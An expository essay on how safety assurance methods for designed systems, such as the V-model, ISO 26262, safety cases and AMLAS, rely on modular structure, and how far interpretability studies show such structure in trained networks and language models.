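# Safety assurance practices that assume a designed modular structure, and what remains of them for trained networks

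## How engineers argue that a designed system is safe

Safety assurance is the work of justifying the claim that a system will not cause unacceptable harm when used as its makers intend. Engineers developed its methods for aircraft, railways, nuclear plants and cars, and most of these methods analyse a system part by part. Engineers state what each part is for, ask how it could fail and what would follow, and use the answers to argue that the whole system is safe. A trained neural network has layers and numerical weights, but these are not parts with stated purposes, because nobody decided that one group of weights would find pedestrians and another would work out the braking distance. This matters because engineers are now using such networks in self-driving vehicles, avionics and medical imaging.

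The established methods have a strong record. The fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). At that rate, a person flying every day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident. The target rate for a catastrophic failure in an airliner is roughly one per billion flight hours, which is too low for testing alone to demonstrate. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that the remaining confidence has to come from a near-complete understanding of how the system works inside.

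### The working vocabulary

No system is perfectly safe, so safety engineers work with risk, which combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. A system counts as safe when its risk falls below the level that society will tolerate. A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. For an automatic brake, one hazard is that the car does not slow down when a pedestrian is standing in the road.

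Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A failure is a departure from the behaviour that people specified or expected. A fault is the cause of a failure, and an error is the wrong internal value or state through which the fault leads to the failure. Suppose a programmer confuses feet with metres in the code of a brake controller. The mistake in the code is the fault. If a pedestrian is 20 metres away and the controller stores the distance as 66 metres, the stored value is the error, and the late braking that results is the failure. A failed component is in turn a fault in the system around it. Accidents can also happen when every component meets its requirements but the combination causes harm. Bloomfield and Rushby call these system failures, and they classify the crash of Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MCAS accidents as either system failures or mixtures of system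 and component failures.

A requirement is an effect that a system must have in the world, such as a car stopping before it hits a person. A specification describes what the system or one of its components must do, precisely enough for engineers to check whether it does. For example, a specification might give the brake pressure a controller must command when it receives a certain signal.

The terms for structure matter most for trained networks. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the international safety standard for car electronics known as ISO 26262, defines an architecture as a representation of structure that lets a reader identify building blocks, their boundaries and their interfaces, and that allocates requirements to those blocks. It defines a component as an element below the system level that is "logically or technically separable", such as a microcontroller. In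 plain terms, this is a part that people have marked off, given a purpose and connected to other parts through declared interfaces.

Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its specification, and validate it by checking whether they specified the right thing.

### Down one arm of the V and up the other

ISO bases its car safety standard on a development process that engineers draw as a V. The left arm runs down from hazards, through safety requirements and architecture, to the specifications of single components. Implementation is at the bottom. The right arm runs up from tests of single components, through tests of combined components, to tests of the whole system. Tests at each level check whether what was built matches the description opposite them on the left arm.

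*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives a public example of the steps. It documents how a Swedish group of companies and researchers developed SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. The group drew up an initial set of system requirements, then held a workshop that identified two hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for no reason, which the group calls ghost braking. They rated missing a pedestrian as more severe, but the driver can still brake in that case, whereas the driver can do almost nothing about ghost braking, which can also be fatal.

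One system safety requirement covers both hazards: the car must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The architecture divides this task among components. Radar tracks objects, a software component calculates the time to collision, a recognition component determines from the camera image whether the object is a pedestrian, and a brake manager sends the command. At the next level down, the group split the requirement into two requirements for the recognition component. It must identify pedestrians whenever the calculated time to collision is under four seconds, which covers the "if", and reject false detections on input unlike its training data, which covers the "only if". The level below that sets numerical limits. The component may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, and must process at least ten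 images a second.

All of this holds only inside the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to be used. SMIRK's domain is deliberately small, covering rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. On the upward side of the V, the group tested the recognition component on images not used in its training, then the assembled system in the simulator.

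Traceability connects the two arms. In civil aviation, engineers have to show at each step of refinement how the result leads back to the original requirements and safety analyses, as NASA researcher Goodloe describes in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*. An assessor can then trace a hazard to the code that addresses it, or start from a piece of code and ask why it exists.

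Bloomfield and Rushby divide verification into three tasks. Engineers must show that the specifications meet the requirements, that the implementation meets the specifications, and that any part of the implementation that no requirement called for has no unacceptable effect. Such parts commonly come from software libraries. For example, a project that needs a few trigonometric functions may install a whole library, and engineers must then account for the functions it doesn't use.

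Engineers often have to return to earlier steps, which the V diagram doesn't show. For example, if fire is a hazard and the designers cannot remove the fuel or the source of ignition, they may add a suppression system. That system can also fail, so they have to add its failure to the list of hazards and repeat the analysis.

### Keeping the critical part small

Assurance at the highest level takes a lot of work, and complexity makes faults more likely and harder to find. Engineers therefore try to partition a system, separating the parts that control hazards from the rest and protecting them from it. For example, a car's music player and its brake controller may share a computer. If a bug in the player could overwrite the controller's memory, the engineers would have to examine the player as strictly as the controller. A partition that prevents this lets them give the player ordinary scrutiny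 and concentrate on the brake controller.

The car standard has four grades of rigour, A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers assign a grade to a hazard, and the requirements that address the hazard inherit that grade. A component with none of those requirements therefore doesn't have to meet the stricter demands.

Architecture extends the same idea to the whole system. It sets up regions that keep a fault in one component from spreading to its neighbours, and it lets the safety argument rest on a few critical components and how they connect. These boundaries only work if operating systems, communication buses and similar mechanisms enforce them in the running system. Bloomfield and Rushby rank that enforcement among the hardest engineering problems in computer science and advise using only well-attested products for it.

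### One braking system, built twice

Consider an emergency braking system in two versions. The first has a camera, an obstacle detector, a planner and a brake controller. The detector receives images and sends the planner a list of objects with their positions. The planner uses that list to decide whether to slow down, and the controller turns the decision into brake pressure. Each component has a written specification. SMIRK closely resembles this version, but uses radar as well as a camera.

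The detector in the first version may well be a trained network, as SMIRK's is, but engineers still defined its boundary and specified its function. After a collision, investigators can check its list of objects to see whether the detector missed the pedestrian or the planner mishandled a correct detection.

The second version is a single network that turns camera images into brake commands. It is modelled on a steering system that NVIDIA engineers built and described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016). They used recordings of human drivers to train one network to turn the pixels from a front-facing camera into a steering command. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. The team wanted to avoid specifying lane markings, guard rails and other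 cars as things to recognise. People choose such intermediate goals partly because they are easy to interpret, but the team argued that training the whole system at once for the final task would eventually lead to better performance.

That argument has some merit. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe how interfaces between separate driving modules can discard sensor information, and how a perception module can score well on measures that have little to do with good planning. They also report that many current "end-to-end" systems keep a lot of visible structure, such as maps of occupied space or separate stages for tracking and prediction, and train all of it to improve the final driving plan. So the two braking systems are the ends of a range, and many real designs lie between them.

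### How training differs from design

Training sets the weights by repeated correction. The engineers choose an arrangement of layers and start the weights at some initial values. They then show the network a recorded image and compare its output with what the human driver did. If the network's output is 0.2 of full braking where the driver applied 0.8, the squared error is 0.36. Averaged over N recorded examples, this gives a quantity called the loss:

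L(w) = (1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ, w) − yᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ the driver's command, and f(xᵢ, w) the output of the network with weights w. Backpropagation calculates how the loss would change with each weight, and the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats both steps many times. The steering network had about 250,000 weights, and large models have billions. The formula has no term for pedestrians, distances or road surfaces. The loss rarely reaches zero, and even zero loss on the training examples would not guarantee a correct output for a new image.

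The diagram of a trained network determines little about what each layer does, even though it looks like an engineering drawing. Engineers settle the diagram before training starts, and the same layers could be trained to steer, brake or tell birds apart. The steering network's designers intended five layers to extract features from the image and three more to act as the controller, but they reported that end-to-end training left no "clean break" between the two functions. Only the first layer, which normalises the image, had an assured job, because the team had coded it by hand and training did not change it.

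Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) applied this point to the car standard in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. They described the layers of such a network as a "generic execution layer", because training implements the function. They argued that the level of the V at which engineers develop distinct units no longer exists, even if someone later finds units with separate functions inside the network, because retraining on slightly different data can rearrange those units. They recommended that the standard not encourage end-to-end use. Their claim about rearrangement is empirical and may be true of some networks but not others.

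A large language model raises the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Engineers first train this kind of network to predict the next word of a text from the words before it, and then train it further for particular tasks. AI developers now write safety arguments about such models, which makes these models the second kind of case alongside the braking system. With a brake, the left arm of the V has a natural starting point, because everyone knows what a brake is for. A language model can produce text on almost any topic, and the National Academies report observes that this makes the conditions of its use harder to characterise for safety purposes. In one traditional hazard analysis method, engineers go through each output and ask what would happen if it were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the list for AI may also have to include "is a lie" and "is offensive".

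Safety practices depend on premises about design, some easier to find than others. ISO states one explicitly when it defines an architecture by its identifiable building blocks. Another is that someone has fully specified the behaviour of every component, which Salay and colleagues, following earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues, inferred from the left side of the V model. For each practice, we can therefore ask which premises about the design it depends on and whether its standards state them.

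## Designed parts and the structure found in trained networks

Most premises behind safety practices reduce to six properties of a system's design. The braking system with separate components has all six if its engineers have done their work. Nobody built any of them into the inside of the single-network version, though training might have produced some. Several studies from 2026 measured how far training produces these properties in other networks.

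### Six properties of a designed system

A system has *identifiable parts* when engineers can say where each component begins and ends. Two engineers with the same drawings of the braking system will agree on which code belongs to the detector.

*Specified parts* have a written specification, such as the numerical limits on SMIRK's recognition component. Without those limits, a tester could observe what the component does but would have no grounds for calling any of its behavior a failure.

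Under *confined interaction*, components affect each other only through their declared interfaces. For example, the planner gets information about pedestrians only from the detector's list of objects. An engineer tracing how a detector fault could reach the brakes therefore only has to consider errors in that list. It may omit an object, include one that isn't there, give a wrong position or arrive late.

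*Known dependence between failures* means that engineers know which components can fail together, and why. The failures don't have to be independent. Suppose engineers add a radar because low sun can blind the camera. The radar keeps working in low sun, but if it shares a power supply with the camera, a fault in that supply stops both.

A design allows *local change* if engineers can alter one component without changing the rest. When the team rewrites the planner, the detector's code stays the same, so its test results still apply. The team only has to test the new planner and its connections.

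In a system with *no unexplained content*, engineers have traced everything to a requirement or shown that it does no harm. If the brake controller contains an old maintenance routine that releases the brake pressure, they must know about it and show that it cannot run on the road.

Real projects have these properties to varying degrees. A specification exists only if someone writes it, so training cannot produce one. But researchers can investigate whether a trained network has separable parts, how strongly those parts affect each other and whether they fail together, because these are facts about the system as built, even if nobody divided it into parts.

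### Separable parts without a designer

Biological and social systems often have separable parts that nobody planned. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) called a system nearly decomposable when interactions among its subsystems are weak, but not negligible, compared with those inside each one. His example was heat in an insulated building whose rooms are divided into cubicles by walls thinner than those between rooms. The cubicles in one room soon reach the same temperature, while heat passes between rooms slowly. Each room therefore behaves almost independently for a short time, and over a longer time the other rooms affect it only through their average temperature.

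Near-decomposability is weaker than confined interaction, and the difference matters for safety. A small heat leak hardly changes a room's average temperature, but a catastrophic failure can come from an influence that is negligible almost all the time. In his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, Paul Cilliers said it was "a little optimistic" to treat the links that cut across a hierarchy as unimportant, because they are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict.

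The measurement of trained networks closest to Simon's idea is in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021). They treated neurons as points and the size of each weight as the strength of a link. An algorithm then divided each network into 12 groups, looking for strong links inside the groups and weak links between them, and did the same for copies of the network with shuffled weights. Large image-recognition networks divided more cleanly than 99 out of 100 of their shuffled copies. The result depended on the training method. A mid-sized image network divided no more cleanly after ordinary training than before it, but in most cases it divided more cleanly if training was combined with pruning, which removes many of the weights.

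This measure uses only the weights, so a cleanly separated group may have no function that anyone could name. By contrast, a network has emergent modularity when training has produced separable functions that nobody specified.

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for such functions directly. They froze a trained network's weights and searched for a subset that could still do one chosen task. A network that had learned both to add and to multiply used partly different weights for the two operations, especially in its inner layers. In another experiment, networks were given four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d. A programmer would write one adder and use it twice, but the networks learned addition twice, in separate weights. When the team removed the weights that one type of network needed for the first sum, its accuracy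 on that sum fell to 2%, while its accuracy on the second stayed at 100%. An engineer who checked one of these adders would therefore still have to check the other.

### Three levels at which functions can separate

The usual evidence that two functions are separate is a *double dissociation*, an idea from the study of brain injuries. Damage to one area impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a different area does the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example of lesions in Broca's area, which impair speech production, and lesions in Wernicke's area, which impair speech comprehension. With a neural network, researchers can cause the damage themselves by silencing chosen neurons (setting their activity to zero).

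A double dissociation is weaker evidence of separate parts than it looks. *Commentary on Thomas* recounts how Plaut (1995) trained a single network to map the spellings of words to their meanings. Damage to one set of connections mainly harmed abstract words, and damage to another set mainly harmed concrete words. Yet the network had no separate part for either kind of word. It used both sets of connections for both kinds, but to different extents. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes apparent double dissociations in a network with only one mechanism and explains them as the extremes of a bell curve.

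Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) applied the test at three levels in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. At the strictest level, each function has its own neurons. At the middle level, functions share neurons but use different combinations of their activity. Suppose two neurons have activities p and q, and one function uses only the sum p + q while another uses only the difference p − q. Silencing either neuron then harms both functions. But on a graph with axes p and q, the sum and the difference correspond to perpendicular directions, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each function its own axis. In a larger network, a function may need several such directions, which together form a subspace.

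At the loosest level, the directions are not perpendicular, for example when one function uses p and the other uses p + q. A rotation cannot give each of these its own axis, but a general linear map can, because it can also stretch and skew the graph.

In symbols, the team looked for a matrix Q that turns the network's activity h into z = Qh. The entries of z fall into three blocks, one for function A, one for function B and a residual block for everything else. At the strictest level Q may only reorder the neurons, at the middle level it may rotate, and at the loosest it may be any invertible matrix that does not distort too much. The team then set one block to zero, converted back to ordinary neuron activity and measured the loss of accuracy on both tasks. Its double dissociation index is

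DDI = max(min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the drops in accuracy on the task that each intervention targeted, and c₁ and c₂ are the drops on the other task. One group of networks had learned to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, with about 87% accuracy on each. Removing the motion block cut accuracy to 51% on motion and 84% on colour. Removing the colour block cut it to 56% on colour and 85% on motion. The smaller drop on a targeted task is about 31 points and the larger drop on the other task is about 4, which gives an index of about 0.28. Reaching this score required a general linear map, as reordering and rotation both gave scores near zero.

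The main experiment used recurrent networks, which process their input step by step and carry an internal state forward. Each had 256 neurons and learned 11 tasks. The team compared two tasks that have no computation in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. It trained two versions with different activation functions, the rules that turn a neuron's total input into its output. Both versions reached over 95% accuracy on every task.

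| Level of separation | DDI, tanh networks | DDI, softplus networks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Separate subspaces after a rotation | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Separate subspaces after a general linear map | 0.47 | 0.70 |

Anyone who examined only single neurons would conclude that the tanh networks had no separable functions. A flexible enough map could create a separation that isn't really there, so Saha and colleagues checked for this in the motion and colour networks. Random maps with the same flexibility scored about 0.001, and maps fitted to shuffled answers scored 0.01. Flexible maps also failed to separate tasks that share a computation. Two pairs of such tasks, for example comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them, never scored above about 0.05.

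The team reports similar separations in ready-made models, between the content and style of images and between the grammar and meaning of sentences. This evidence is weaker because the team only checked whether items close together in a subspace share the relevant property, such as artistic style, without silencing any part of the models. ResNets, a common family of image networks, showed little separation of style even by this test.

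Networks can also pack many features into a limited number of dimensions, which researchers call superposition. It is one reason single neurons are hard to interpret. Saha and colleagues distinguish it from modularity because one cannot tell from shared dimensions alone whether one function can break while another keeps working.

### Languages, subjects and kinds of reasoning

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, looked for specialised neurons in three language models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. They used two sets of four categories. The first was academic subjects (quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science), and the second was English, Spanish, Chinese and program code. They scored each neuron on each category by dividing its average activity on that category by the sum of its averages on all four.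 A neuron with no preference scores 25% on every category, and they counted a neuron as strongly selective if it scored above 60% on any one.

None of the 939,008 neurons passed 60% for an academic subject. Yet a simple linear classifier could identify the subject from the models' activity more than 85% of the time, so the activity contained this information without any neurons dedicated to it. For languages and code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of the neurons in each model passed 60%.

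The team then silenced the 2% of neurons most selective for each category and compared the effect with that of silencing equally many random neurons. Silencing a language's neurons cut the probability that the models gave to the correct next piece of text by an average factor of 6 to 29, while performance on the other languages hardly changed. Silencing a subject's neurons lowered accuracy by 12 to 18 percentage points on that subject and by 3 to 8 points on the others. Armstrong and colleagues describe the pattern for subjects as flat, which seems a little strong, but the subjects are much less cleanly separated than the languages.

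They also gave the models 150 mathematics word problems in English. Silencing the code-selective neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points more than silencing random neurons did. In the 3-billion-weight model, accuracy was 37% with no neurons silenced, 29% with random neurons silenced and 5% with the code-selective ones silenced. Silencing the Chinese-selective neurons lowered that model's accuracy by 10 points but made little difference to the other two models. With so few problems, these figures are rough. In one model, silencing random neurons appeared to raise accuracy by five points, which the team attributes to chance.

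The team attributes the separation to differences in the training text. Chinese and English share few characters or words, so training on each mostly adjusts different weights, whereas biology and physics questions are written in much the same English. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it by varying the training data.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found more structure than this in six larger models, with 24 to 123 billion weights. They used 46 tasks in four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain. These were language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about other people. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 132 − 129 and 130 − 129. The team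 estimated the contribution of neuron i as

(zᵢ − zᵢ′) × ∂L/∂zᵢ

where zᵢ and zᵢ′ are the neuron's activity on the two problems and L measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the wrong one. A neuron scores high only if its activity differs between the two problems and the answer depends on that activity.

For each task, the team kept the top 0.1% of neurons. On average, two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons, and two tasks from different domains shared 3.0%. A clustering algorithm that wasn't given the domain labels sorted the tasks into nearly the same four groups. Disrupting the top neurons for one task lowered accuracy by 25.9 points on other tasks in its domain, but by only 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. The separation was clearest for language, while the difference for social reasoning was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

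The separation is clearest among the few most important neurons. When the team widened the selection in one model from 0.1% to 5% of neurons, the damage to other domains rose from about 2 points to nearly 17, compared with 43 within the domain. The damage also depends on how the neurons are disrupted. The team had replaced each neuron's activity with its activity on the alternative problem, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When it set the neurons to zero instead, the damage to formal reasoning fell from 33 points to 6. So this model could do most of its formal reasoning without these neurons, even though wrong signals from them did a lot of damage.

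The two teams measured different things, so their findings on subjects and on kinds of reasoning do not necessarily contradict each other. Armstrong and colleagues measured where a neuron is most active, while Han and colleagues measured how much the answer depends on it. An academic subject also mixes several kinds of reasoning. Both teams found that code and mathematics draw on some of the same neurons. The difference in model size could also matter, since neither team tried its method on the other's models.

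Subjects might also separate at the level of subspaces, which Armstrong and colleagues did not test. The 85% figure is not enough to show that they do, because a network can carry information that an observer can decode but that its output hardly depends on. In the motion and colour networks, for example, Saha and colleagues found a single direction that predicted the strength of the motion signal well, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a point.

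### Comparing the findings with the six properties

Of the six properties, trained networks come closest to having *identifiable parts*. Researchers can locate neurons or subspaces that matter much more for one function than for another. But the boundary of such a group depends partly on the analyst, who decides whether to keep 0.1% of the neurons or 2%, and which kinds of map to allow. The neurons are also scattered. Han and colleagues found neurons for different kinds of reasoning within the same layers, and Armstrong and colleagues found at least one selective neuron in every block of 128 neighbouring neurons. The memory protection that separates a music player from a brake controller has no obvious counterpart in trained networks.

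For *confined interaction*, the evidence consists of average side effects. An average loss of 2.5 points in other domains is small, but it does not show what happens on a rare input where the influence is large. An enforced interface rules such influences out. Silencing a function is also a mild test, because it only shows what happens when the function is missing. A detector that reports a clear road when a pedestrian is standing in it can be more dangerous than one that reports nothing, since the planner can react to a missing report. The gap between 6 and 33 points in formal reasoning suggests that the difference between a missing output and a wrong one can be large inside networks too.

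None of these studies measured how often two functions fail on the same input, which engineers would need for *known dependence between failures*. A double dissociation shows that an experimenter can damage either function without damaging the other, but low sun in a camera image might still disrupt both. Functions that can be damaged separately can also depend on a shared part of the network. When Saha and colleagues removed the residual block from the motion and colour networks, accuracy fell from 87% to about 72% on both tasks.

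*Local change* would require the structure to stay where it is when engineers retrain the network. There is some evidence that the same kinds of separation recur across networks. Ten motion and colour networks with different random starting points gave similar scores, and the pattern of overlap between tasks was similar in all six models that Han and colleagues studied. However, Saha and colleagues fitted a new map to each network, and their tanh and softplus networks organised the same tasks differently despite learning them equally well. No team retrained a network on slightly different data to see whether the same neurons kept their functions, so these results neither confirm nor refute Salay and colleagues' claim that retraining can rearrange a network's units. Csordás and colleagues suspected that even the separation they had found between adding and multiplying might be too weak to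 stop further training on one from disturbing the other.

Engineers would need a complete account of the network to show that there is *no unexplained content*, and these methods give only partial accounts. About 99% of the neurons that Armstrong and colleagues examined had no strong preference for any language or for code, though they may still do something. The residual block clearly does something, but Saha and colleagues leave open how it is organised. These three studies also started from functions that the researchers had chosen, so they would have missed any function that nobody thought of.

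Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, do not choose the functions in advance. Their algorithm sorts a model's neurons and a collection of text samples into modules at the same time, without topic labels. The method requires every neuron to belong to exactly one module, and the analyst sets the number of modules, so the resulting division is not evidence that the network itself divides completely into separate functions.

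The remaining item is *specified parts*. Researchers can label a group of neurons after training, but a label provides much less information than a specification. "Code-selective" seemed a good description of one group until the mathematics test showed that more than code depended on it.

The labels also name topics, whereas safety engineers need parts that correspond to hazards. In a single braking network, missed pedestrians and ghost braking could both come from errors in the same judgement about whether someone is in the way. Tasks that share a computation did not separate in the recurrent networks, so a separate part behind each of these errors would be surprising. The same problem applies to a language model that answers medical questions, where one hazard is a wrong dose. Biomedicine was among the subjects for which Armstrong and colleagues found no strongly selective neurons. Even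 if they had found a distinct biomedical group, it would presumably produce the right doses as well as the wrong ones.

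## Safety cases: from claims about parts to a claim about the whole

Before a system goes into use, engineers have to combine what they know about its parts into a judgement about the whole. They do this in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). UK regulations from 1992 require them for offshore oil and gas installations. Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have been adapting them to large language models.

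### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car brakes in time for a pedestrian". Evidence is a test result, a proof or some other record that establishes a fact. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument as a rule that connects what we know to the claim we are investigating. Suppose a detector found 95 of the 100 pedestrians in a set of test images. This evidence supports the claim that the car brakes in time only if someone can argue that the images resemble what the car will encounter on the road and that finding 95 out of 100 pedestrians is enough.

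Engineers usually draw safety cases as diagrams, in one of two notations. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a claim is a "goal", evidence is a "solution", and a "strategy" explains how a goal divides into smaller goals. Other boxes hold context, assumptions and justifications. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. The other notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), has one type of box for each term in its name.

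GSN and CAE differ in how they treat the reasoning behind a division. In GSN, justifying an inference is optional, as *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) points out. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) follows a stricter rule, common in CAE. Anyone who breaks a claim into subclaims must add a "side-claim" explaining why the subclaims are enough, unless they logically imply the claim. Premises about a system's design usually belong in this explanation, so if a GSN diagram omits it, the reader has to guess the argument's assumptions.

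### The decomposition step

A decomposition step supports one claim by splitting it into subclaims. In symbols,

(C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ ∧ W) → C

where C is the claim, C₁ to Cₙ are the subclaims, ∧ means "and", and W is the side condition that makes the inference work. Some steps don't need a W. If event a always comes before c, and c always comes before b, then a always comes before b. Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, use this example in a formal account of when a reader can trust the claim at the top of a safety case. All the evidence must be adequate for the claims it supports, and in every decomposition the truth of the subclaims must guarantee the truth of the claim above them.

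When engineers split a claim by components, logic alone does not provide that guarantee. They also need W, the premise that the system has no other components and that the argument covers how the components interact.

In the braking system with separate components, the subclaims could be that the camera delivers clear images, the detector lists every pedestrian, the planner requests braking whenever a listed pedestrian is in the way, and the controller applies the pressure that the planner requests. The car could still hit someone even if all four were true. An old maintenance routine that none of the subclaims cover might release the brake pressure. Or the detector's specification might allow it 0.2 seconds to process an image, while the planner treats the positions it receives as current. At 70 km/h the car travels almost four metres in that time, so it would brake that much too late.

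Engineers can find evidence for W in the design. The architecture lists the components, the interface descriptions include timing, and memory protection stops other software from accessing the controller's memory. This evidence doesn't make W certain, but an assessor knows where to look for mistakes.

For the single-network version, arguing from the safety of each layer to the safety of the network fails because the claim that a layer is safe has no usable content. A layer turns one list of numbers into another, and nobody has specified which numbers it should produce. The side condition is easy to meet, since the layers are all there is inside the network and the wiring diagram shows every connection between them.

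Inspecting the layer would not fill that gap. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. In such a network, an engineer could double the weights leading into a neuron, along with its constant term, and halve the weights leading out of it. The layer's output would change, but every brake command would stay the same. The engineer could also keep that layer the same and alter the next one so that the car never braked. Whether a layer is "safe" therefore depends on all the other layers, so a safety claim about one layer is a claim about the whole network.

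The engineers could instead divide the network into groups of neurons that researchers have identified by experiment. The subclaims would have more content, since each group's function is at least roughly known, but W would lack support because these experiments leave much of the network unexplained. Unless interpretability researchers can explain the rest, the engineers must choose between listing every part without knowing what each one does and listing only the parts whose functions are known.

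### Dividing the argument without dividing the network

A safety case can divide its main claim in other ways, and most large cases combine several.

| Division | Example subclaims | What the completeness argument must show |
|---|---|---|
| By component | The detector meets its specification; the planner meets its specification | The components are all there is, and the argument covers their interactions |
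| By hazard | The car does not miss pedestrians; it does not brake for no reason | No other hazard matters, including combinations of the listed ones |
| By life-cycle stage | The training data are adequate; the testing is adequate | The list includes every stage that could introduce a danger, and the argument covers problems that pass from one stage to another |
| By deployment setting | The car is safe in daylight; it is safe at dusk | The settings cover all actual use |

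Only dividing a safety case by component requires the system to have a designed internal structure. Developers could divide the case by hazard, stage or setting even for a network whose internal workings nobody understands, but each of these divisions needs its own argument that it is complete, and evidence for one doesn't carry over to another.

SMIRK's developers split their "if and only if" braking requirement logically into two subclaims that together cover all of it. But the requirement covers only the two hazards identified in their workshop, missed pedestrians and ghost braking. If a car can also brake at the right moment but so hard that it skids on a wet bend, the workshop's list is incomplete, and testing for the two listed hazards will not reveal the omission.

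The gap is easier to see in a numerical case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component*, 2026) contains a worked safety case for a coding agent at a company it calls RobotCorp. Its top claim is that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is less than 1 in 10,000. For any list of n hazards,

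P(harm) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ + p_other

where each p is the probability of harm from one listed hazard and p_other is the probability of harm from anything else. The inequality holds even if the hazards tend to occur together. Suppose that RobotCorp lists ten hazards and shows that each has a probability below 1 in 200,000. Together they use up half of the permitted 1 in 10,000. RobotCorp then has to show that p_other fits into the other half, and its tests of the ten hazards say nothing about that. The case as published does not conclude that the agent is safe to deploy, only that RobotCorp could make such an argument once it had installed the planned controls and gathered the evidence.

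Operating conditions raise a similar problem. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists conditions that could affect a stop-sign detector, with four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, damage to the sign and how much of the sign is hidden. These make 1,728 combinations, yet the list, meant only as an illustration, omits snow. People also choose categories that make sense to them, but a network's errors might depend on something no one thought to list, such as the colour of the wall behind the sign.

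### A safety case that follows the stages of development

Paterson and colleagues at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), the best-known method for arguing by life-cycle stage. SMIRK's developers used it for their safety case. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, the requirements for the network, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. Each stage has a GSN diagram with blanks for engineers to fill in.

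In the York team's main example, a car must recognise stop signs. In the scoping stage, engineers work out what the car needs from its detector. It must find any stop sign within 80 metres in at least 95% of camera frames, place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames. The detector can miss a sign in up to 5% of frames because a separate decision component combines the results from many frames. At 50 km/h, a car takes nearly six seconds to cover 80 metres. If its camera supplies ten frames a second, the detector gets about 57 chances to find the sign and is allowed to miss it in about three of them.

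Next, the engineers translate these requirements into a measure that suits a network. The example requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score reflects missed signs, false detections and the overlap between the predicted and true outlines. Because it combines three requirements, good performance on one could offset poor performance on another. Paterson and colleagues therefore ask the engineers to show that a network with this score meets all three.

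The data stage has four criteria: relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. In the example, the images come from Germany, so the team has to remove those showing signs that do not exist on British roads. During training, the engineers record each decision and their reasons for it. They then verify the network on data that its developers have not used, including deliberately difficult images such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. Finally, they install the network on the car's computer and repeat the verification there, because that computer stores the weights less precisely, which could make the network less accurate.

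None of these stages requires the network to have internal parts. AMLAS's main premise about design concerns the system around the network. Engineers can justify the 95% figure only because they know the frame rate, the braking distance and how the decision component combines detections. AMLAS states this premise openly. The GSN diagram for the scoping stage includes the system architecture as context, along with the assumption that engineers have already identified the safety requirements that apply to the network.

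Engineers could apply AMLAS to the single-network brake by treating the entire network as one component. The network would then have to meet the whole requirement to brake at the right time and at no other, because no planner or decision component would meet part of it. The engineers could also no longer use the reasoning that made 95% acceptable.

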